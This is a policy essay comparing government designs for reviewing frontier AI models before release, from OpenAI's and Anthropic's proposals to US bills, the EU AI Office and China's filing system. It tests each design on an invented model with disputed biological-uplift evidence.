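In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, and a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing such projects before they received funding. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three.

The department did not name the committee's members or publish their reasoning. The public learned from the journal *Science* in February 2019 that the committee had approved two bird-flu projects the previous year. The department argued that its reviews contained confidential details from grant applications, which competitors could use. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that, because the experiments might start a pandemic, the people at risk were entitled to know why officials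 thought the benefits justified the risk.

Three cases in five years could mean that very few projects were dangerous or that very few reached the committee. Outsiders could not tell which, because the committee saw only what a funding agency sent it. The National Institutes of Health decided, for example, that a grant involving coronavirus work in Wuhan did not need the committee's review. In January 2023 GAO criticised the standard for referring projects as vague and recommended that the department share more non-sensitive information about its reviews.

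Reform was slow. A 2024 policy extended the oversight to research funded by any federal agency, but in May 2025, just before the policy took effect, Trump ordered a replacement. The order called for a public source of information on dangerous projects, including those the government had stopped, if the law allowed their disclosure.

For AI models, the equivalent of the missing referrals would be the models that officials looked at briefly and decided not to review. A report that counted only full reviews would leave them out.

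### Why a divided review is harder to see into

An agency that holds another agency's classified information normally can't release it without the other's consent. If CAISSI wrote a report using a result from the NSA and another from the Department of Energy, each of those agencies could strike out its own part. Agencies also tend to object to passages that only hint at their work. If each of five agencies independently objected to 20 per cent of the paragraphs, and any objection was enough to remove one, about 33 per cent (0.8^5) would survive. The same calculation applies when five agencies can each veto a model's release, but nobody has a commercial interest in getting the paragraphs published quickly.

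A request for records can also fail to reach the most relevant office. The October refusal covered records of four defendants, and the NSA, which sets the secret threshold, was not one of them. The Super Intelligence Force's records may be even harder to get, because courts have held that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover White House units whose only job is to advise the president. If CAISSI's leaders work more closely with the White House, some of their correspondence could become harder to get than it was at Commerce.

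Congressional oversight is also divided. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, the House Science Committee oversees NIST, and the Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls. Each committee can get a truthful answer about one part of a review without ever seeing the whole decision.

Having several agencies gives outsiders more places to ask and more officials who may talk to reporters. Most of the framework's known contents became public through such officials. But leaks are a poor substitute for a public record because leakers choose what to include. A single agency should control the review file and publish from it. The others could have ten working days to object to specific passages in writing, after which silence would count as consent. That rule would have to bind them in advance, since CAISI can't override the NSA on its own.

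### A workable minimum

A basic reporting system could consist of four things:

- **Entry criteria.** The government publishes the kinds of ability that bring a model into review, the time limits and the official who decides. The exact tests and scores stay secret.
- **A yearly table.** It gives the number of models that officials screened, fully reviewed, cleared, cleared with conditions, held and recalled, together with the median and longest durations.
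- **Notice of any restriction.** Within two working days, the responsible official publishes the model's name, the uses that must stop, the hazard, the legal power and the date the restriction expires.
- **A classified annex for Congress.** The leaders of every committee that oversees a participating agency receive the same case-by-case account, including objections that officials overruled.

The public items pose little risk of guiding attackers, because none contains a method or a detailed finding. A notice that a model has a serious jailbreak might prompt people to look for it, but officials would publish the notice only when they restricted the model, and users would see the restriction anyway. For example, the June shutdown of Fable 5 was news within hours.

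The small number of cases is a more serious problem. If the government reviews 40 models a year from a handful of developers and holds one, reporters will soon guess which. This could hurt a company that quietly abandoned an unannounced model after a bad result. The table could combine such cases with ordinary withdrawals and appear some months after the year ends. CFIUS publishes yearly counts without naming the companies, but it has far more cases, which makes each company harder to identify.

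Developers might also stop volunteering models if they expected bad publicity. The minimum keeps their test results private, as promised in the testing agreements, and developers could still negotiate over whether findings are published. A developer that objected even to an anonymous count would be asking for a lot of secrecy.

Officials could meet all these requirements and still reveal little. If they finished 38 reviews in 10 days each and two in 150 days each, the average would be only 17 days, so they should also report the longest duration. They could also do the review work before the official start, as OIRA does with informal reviews. The count of days should therefore begin when any official first examines a model or asks a developer to delay or limit it. For GPT-5.6, that would be before the limited preview began on June 26. Officials should also report both outcomes, unlike the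 government's count of 39 disclosed software flaws, which omitted the number it kept secret.

Members of Congress who read the annex can't discuss it in public, but an unclassified cover page could at least state how many times officials overruled an agency's objection. Congress would also have to write the requirements into law. Clinton's order gives nobody a right to enforce OIRA's disclosure duties in court, and a president could withdraw a similar order on AI as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum.

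## Five complete designs tested on one model release

Companies, legislators and foreign governments have described most of the ways to organise a review of AI models. In some designs, a public laboratory can only test and advise. In China, the internet regulator must accept a chatbot before the public can use it. Running the same invented model through five designs is the easiest way to see the differences.

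### The invented model

An American developer plans to start selling a model over the internet in 45 days. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, and over the past three years the company has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. The model and the company exceed every size threshold in the American proposals below.

Nobody disputes that the model is good at hacking, since it broke into a defended test network unaided in six runs out of ten, but the biological findings are disputed. A university laboratory gave 40 novices the model and 40 others only a search engine, then asked everyone to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure on paper. Workable plans came from 24 people with the model and 14 with the search engine, a gap of 25 percentage points. A contractor working for the developer ran a smaller trial with 20 people in each group and counted 9 workable plans with the model and 8 without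 it, a gap of 5 points.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4 to 46 points for the laboratory's trial and about −26 to 36 points for the contractor's smaller trial, so the contractor's trial can't rule out a large effect. A new trial with 200 people in each group would narrow the margin of error to about 10 points either way, but it would take 60 days and finish 15 days after the planned launch. A good design would let somebody delay the launch until then, or at least keep the biological answers switched off.

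### Testing with no power to block

Britain has worked this way since November 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department, which gives it access to the expertise of the intelligence and defence agencies. It tests models by agreement with their developers, does not certify any model as safe and is not a regulator. Anthropic submits its models to both the British institute and its American counterpart before release, and has called for sustained investment in evaluators. In the test case, the institute would send its findings to the developer, which could launch on day 45 regardless of the findings.

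OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, proposes making such tests compulsory in the United States. Once CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, had enough staff and computing power, it would examine the most capable models before their public release, with people and data from the security and scientific agencies. It would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. A separate rule would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised evaluation.

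Under OpenAI's design, CAISI can't refuse a release but can delay one, because the developer must wait until the evaluation ends or the time limit runs out. OpenAI leaves the length of that limit to Congress, and the outcome of the test case depends on it. With a 30-day limit, CAISI would report a strong hacking result and an open question about biology, and the developer could launch on day 45 without an answer. With a 60-day limit, the larger trial could finish before launch.

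Khan (2026) borrows OpenAI's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for a line-by-line critique. Khan argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission is not really a gate. The deadline rule makes this worse, because the requirement is weakest when the testers are busiest. Khan would rather extend the deadline by a limited time than allow automatic release, and in the test case 15 days would be enough. Khan also doubts the need for the private assessors that OpenAI wants CAISI to certify. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent.

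Others think government should go no further than advice. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing models would concentrate power in the few companies and officials with access to them, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. In *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who does not share Howard's view of the risks, still welcomed the aims of OpenAI's proposal but warned that "details matter".

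Howard's argument is fairly strong for hacking, where defenders can use the same model and a developer can cut off abusers. It is weaker for biology because, as Khan points out, publishing a warning does not prevent the release, and liability does not undo a catastrophe. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the process has real value, but thinks that losing any way to block a release does reduce safety.

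### One agency with power over releases

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the government should be able to "block or deter" models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The longer framework that Anthropic (2026) published with it is more tentative about how to do this. It does not name the agency and offers a set of options that Congress could combine. It also raises the possibility of licensing the independent evaluators who examine models, though the models themselves would not need a licence.

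Developers would test their own models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate research that could worsen those risks. They would publish a summary when they released a substantially more capable model and a broader risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review the risk report and publish its own opinion. The agency could act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

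The framework includes several possible checks on the agency. One would require it to go to court for any remedy, with temporary measures in an emergency. Another would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

In the test case, the evaluator's last review might be months old, and the developer's summary isn't due until launch day. Unless the evaluator looked at the new model early, the agency might not see the biological results until the model was on sale, so any block would probably come after launch. The agency would have grounds to act if the evaluator agreed with the university laboratory, but not if the evaluator called the evidence inconclusive and Congress had limited the agency to the listed violations.

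In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would make the Department of Energy responsible for reviewing models before release. Developers could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in the department's testing programme and handed over whatever it requested, including the code, training data and weights. The programme would run classified tests and give each developer a report. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the department would recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

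Hawley's office promised "real transparency" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), but the bill would make developers transparent mostly to the government. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new money and no formal power to regulate developers, but called it a de facto regulatory scheme because a developer that withheld information would face a penalty.

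Energy would receive and test the invented model, and its laboratories could examine the biology as well as the hacking. But the bill sets no pass mark and no deadline. If taking part means only handing over the files, the developer could launch on day 45 even if Energy's tests went badly. If it means waiting for the tests to end, Energy could delay the launch indefinitely. A developer that launched 15 days too early would face a fine of at least $15 million, roughly two days' revenue for this company. The bill does not require Energy to consult the NSA or the Department of Health and Human Services.

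The European Union also has a single supervisor, the AI Office within the European Commission, but it doesn't approve models before release. A developer that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice sends the office a report on a new model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can test a model, require safeguards, order a withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The invented model would go on sale in Europe on day 45. If the larger trial confirmed the danger, the office could restrict the model after day 60, when Europeans would already have had it for at least two weeks.

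### A committee of agencies, and the bill that dropped it

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published an outline for dealing with extreme AI risks. They considered giving oversight to a new committee of agencies, an existing department such as Commerce, or a new agency. Developers would need a licence before releasing a frontier model, and reviewers would consider only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

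A committee would have experts in each field review the disputed biology and the undisputed hacking ability. The senators did not write a full procedure for it, but the CFIUS time limits suggest how long the delay could be. Under those limits, the invented model would still be in its first 45-day review on the planned launch date. The biological dispute would probably lead to an investigation, and if the members still disagreed, the president might not decide until day 120. The committee would have the larger trial's result long before then, but one unconvinced member could still delay the decision until the deadline.

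The bill that followed in December 2024 placed the review in Commerce instead. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would create an AI Safety Review Office under a Senate-confirmed under secretary. Eight named agencies, including the NSA, Energy, and Health and Human Services, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could have a budget of $50 million and up to 50 staff outside the normal civil service rules, which would help it compete for engineers. The under secretary would coordinate with the other agencies "as the Under Secretary determines appropriate", so none of them would have a veto.

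The developer would run an evaluation the office designed and send in the results. The office would have to establish a baseline of what a person could do without the model, and the evaluation would measure how much the model increased the risk. This suits the disputed biology well, because both trials in the test case tried to measure that increase. The under secretary could prohibit a release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the danger, but would have to explain the decision.

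The office would have 90 days after accepting the developer's notice to decide, and five more to announce the result. If it accepted the notice on day 0, the answer could come as late as day 95, 50 days after the planned launch. A developer that was refused could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary. If each step took the full time and the developer needed no time to prepare, it would wait 95 days for the first review, 95 for the second and 90 for the appeal, or 280 days in total.

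The bill requires a developer to give notice and makes it a crime to knowingly release a prohibited model, but it doesn't clearly require the developer to wait for a decision before release. The Commerce Secretary could set timetables by regulation, which might close this gap. Without such a rule, the developer could launch on day 45, halfway through the review, and risk a later prohibition, though a cautious developer would wait.

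The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Having a single decision-maker avoids the stalemate a committee can produce, and the bill still brings in more of the relevant experts than Executive Order 14409 does. But a 90-day period is longer than necessary to obtain 15 days.

### Private verifiers and an emergency order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July 2026 with four colleagues. Under the bill, private companies would assess developers, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, stressed that it does not treat every developer the same way.

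The bill would place its heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary at Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer was managing catastrophic risks acceptably, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits above its risks. The verifier would report at least every six months, and Commerce could demand an extra assessment at any time. The developer would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time it launches.

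This schedule does not require a verdict on the invented model before it launches on day 45. Suppose Commerce orders an extra assessment and the verifier reports on day 20 that the developer should strengthen its biological safeguards. The developer has until day 34 to respond, and the verifier has until day 41 to say whether the response is good enough. The developer has until day 50, five days after the launch, to send that opinion to Commerce. Commerce would have the original report on day 20 but would have to decide for itself whether to step in.

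A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. A provisional order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new written finding each time.

The provisional order suits the test case better than anything in the other designs. If the Secretary issued one on day 44, it could last until day 89, well after the larger trial ended. The order could be limited to particular uses, so the developer might still launch on day 45 with the model's biological answers switched off. But to issue it, the Secretary would have to make a preliminary determination that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and one alarming trial contradicted by a smaller one may not seem enough to meet that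 legal test.

The FRONTIER Act would fix much of what was wrong with the June letter to Anthropic. An order would have to describe the risk, the restrictions, the timetable and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 more. The Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and bear the burden of proof. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. Officials might still try to justify an export restriction on another ground.

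However, the Secretary would have to consult only the new under secretary, whom the Secretary appoints and may overrule. The NSA and Energy would have no guaranteed part in the decision. A verifier could hire specialists as subcontractors, but in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) expects private companies to have more trouble getting classified information than a government agency would. Sexton also worries that verifiers could approve models without proper scrutiny because the developers pay them. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. But it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

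Sexton's main objection is that the bill never requires anyone, public or private, to decide before launch whether to block a model. Sexton wants such a decision for every frontier model and would accept either CAISI or private verifiers as the reviewer. CAISI could more easily use secret evidence, but as part of the executive branch it would be exposed to pressure from the White House. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, since the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will.

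Even if Congress passed the bill, the verifiers would not start work soon. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable verifier to hire one. The ban on overlapping state laws has no such delay. Khan warned that OpenAI's proposal could likewise eliminate state rules before the federal system was ready to replace them.

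The bill went to House committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in early September. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### One filing office for several ministries

China has the most experience reviewing AI services before release. Seven government bodies jointly issued its generative AI rules in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads the work, and the others include the ministries responsible for industry, science, education and the police. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot files with the regulator's office in its own province and doesn't have to approach each ministry.

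The company submits a security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office checks the documents, usually tries out the model, and passes the case to the national regulator. If the regulator accepts the filing, the company receives a number that it must display to users.

A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of them. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. This is a sensible way to limit both kinds of error, whatever one thinks of the questions, many of which concern politics. The other risks include discrimination, privacy and inaccurate answers.

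The rules set no overall deadline for this assessment. Chinese lawyers and filing agents commonly estimate that it takes three to six months. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A government can therefore process several filings a week, but many of the filings were for narrow services, and the regulator doesn't publish the number it turned away.

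If the invented developer were Chinese and filed on day 0, it could expect an answer between about days 90 and 180. The larger biological trial would be over by then, but the regulator might never ask for the results, because the standard mainly tests what a chatbot says to the public. A model that is good at hacking could do well if it answers political questions carefully. While waiting, the company could offer the model to customers abroad, since the rules cover services to the public in mainland China.

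The filing office would be the easiest part for other countries to copy. An American version could take one submission on behalf of every agency without adopting the regulator's unlimited time or broad political criteria.

### The results compared

The table includes both a committee with CFIUS's time limits and the bill that replaced the committee idea. Delays are counted from day 0, when the developer files, and the launch is due on day 45.

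| Design | Who receives and tests it | Who can hold it | Longest delay | What the public learns | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's proposal** | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Nobody, once time runs out | The limit Congress sets | Findings and the developer's response | Launch with the biology unresolved |
| **Anthropic's framework** | Developer and private evaluator test; one agency reads the reports | The agency, perhaps only through a court | Until the developer corrects the violation | Test summary, risk report and evaluator's review | Agency acts after launch |
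| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** | Energy | Energy, if the developer doesn't take part | No limit | No required publication | Bad result doesn't stop the launch, or paperwork does |
| **Committee like CFIUS** | Lead department receives; member agencies test | Any member, until the president decides | 120 days | Yearly counts and any presidential ban | Hold long after the trial ends |
| **2024 Senate bill** | Commerce office receives; developer runs the office's test | Under secretary | 95 days, or 280 with a second review and appeal | No required publication; Congress gets yearly statistics | 50-day hold to settle a 15-day question |
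| **FRONTIER Act** | Private verifier assesses; Commerce gets the reports | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Developer's report, redacted assessment and final orders | Nobody decides before launch |
| **China's filing system** | Provincial and national internet regulator | The regulator | No limit; usually three to six months | The service's name on a list | Tests miss the hacking and biological risks |

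Most of these designs give the reviewer either no power to wait or far more time than the case needs. OpenAI's proposal would work well with a 60-day limit or with the short extension that Khan suggests. The FRONTIER Act allows a hold of about the right length, but only if a politician calls the evidence an emergency. A better rule for this case would let the lead agency extend a review once, for a test that has already started and has a fixed end date.

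The designs also differ in who would settle the biological dispute. Under the 2024 bill, scientists from Health and Human Services could examine both trials and notice that the smaller one proves little. OpenAI's proposal would bring in similar experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer might depend on which verifier the developer had hired. Under Anthropic's framework, it might depend on how firmly the evaluator worded its conclusion, and an evaluator who expects to be hired again has some reason to call the result "inconclusive". Anthropic suggests reducing that incentive by paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones at random.

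If both trials instead found nothing but the White House wanted a favour from the developer, OpenAI's proposal would be the safest, because CAISI would have no clearance to withhold, although officials could still threaten to use other laws. Under the version of Anthropic's framework with the strongest checks, the agency would have to point to a listed violation and persuade a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could impose a provisional order for up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until a final order followed. The Secretary would need to state a basis for the order and send it to Congress within three days, but a month's delay may be enough to make a developer negotiate. A design that handles uncertain biological evidence well can therefore be fairly easy to abuse.

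### The same model with downloadable weights

If the developer plans to publish the weights on day 45 instead of selling access, any hold has to begin before launch. A promise to switch off biological answers also offers much less protection, because users can remove the safeguards.

The designs that rely on correction after release do worst. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could fine the developer or stop its next model, but it couldn't restrict the one already released. The EU's AI Office could order a recall, but it couldn't restrict the model either. OpenAI's time limit would matter even more, since a 30-day limit would allow the weights to be released before the larger trial ended. Khan adds that the proposal's incident reports would stop working, because the developer could no longer see what people did with the model.

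Both Senate bills expressly treat open-source release as deployment. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Energy could block release of the weights by refusing to accept that the developer had met its obligations, if the courts allowed such a broad reading of the bill. The 2024 bill gives a clearer power to refuse but does not require developers to wait for a decision. That gap is dangerous here because a developer could publish the weights on day 45, making a prohibition on day 95 useless.

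The senators' earlier outline handles this version best. Under its tiers, the developer could get a licence to serve vetted customers on day 45 and apply again to release the weights after the larger trial. Hospitals and banks could use the model to find their security flaws, and the developer could not take the irreversible step of releasing the weights while the biological risk was uncertain.

The FRONTIER Act allows almost the same result. Publishing the weights of a model already on sale can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. The Commerce Secretary can also limit an order to one channel of access, so the developer could sell the model online while the weights stayed private. A provisional order before day 45 would cover the rest of the trial. If the trial confirmed the danger, the Secretary could keep renewing a final order by making about four new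 findings a year. An order issued a day late would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

China's system would barely apply to the release itself. Its rules cover companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a company that downloaded the weights and used them to offer a public chatbot there would have to deal with the regulator, while someone who ran the same weights privately in another country would not.
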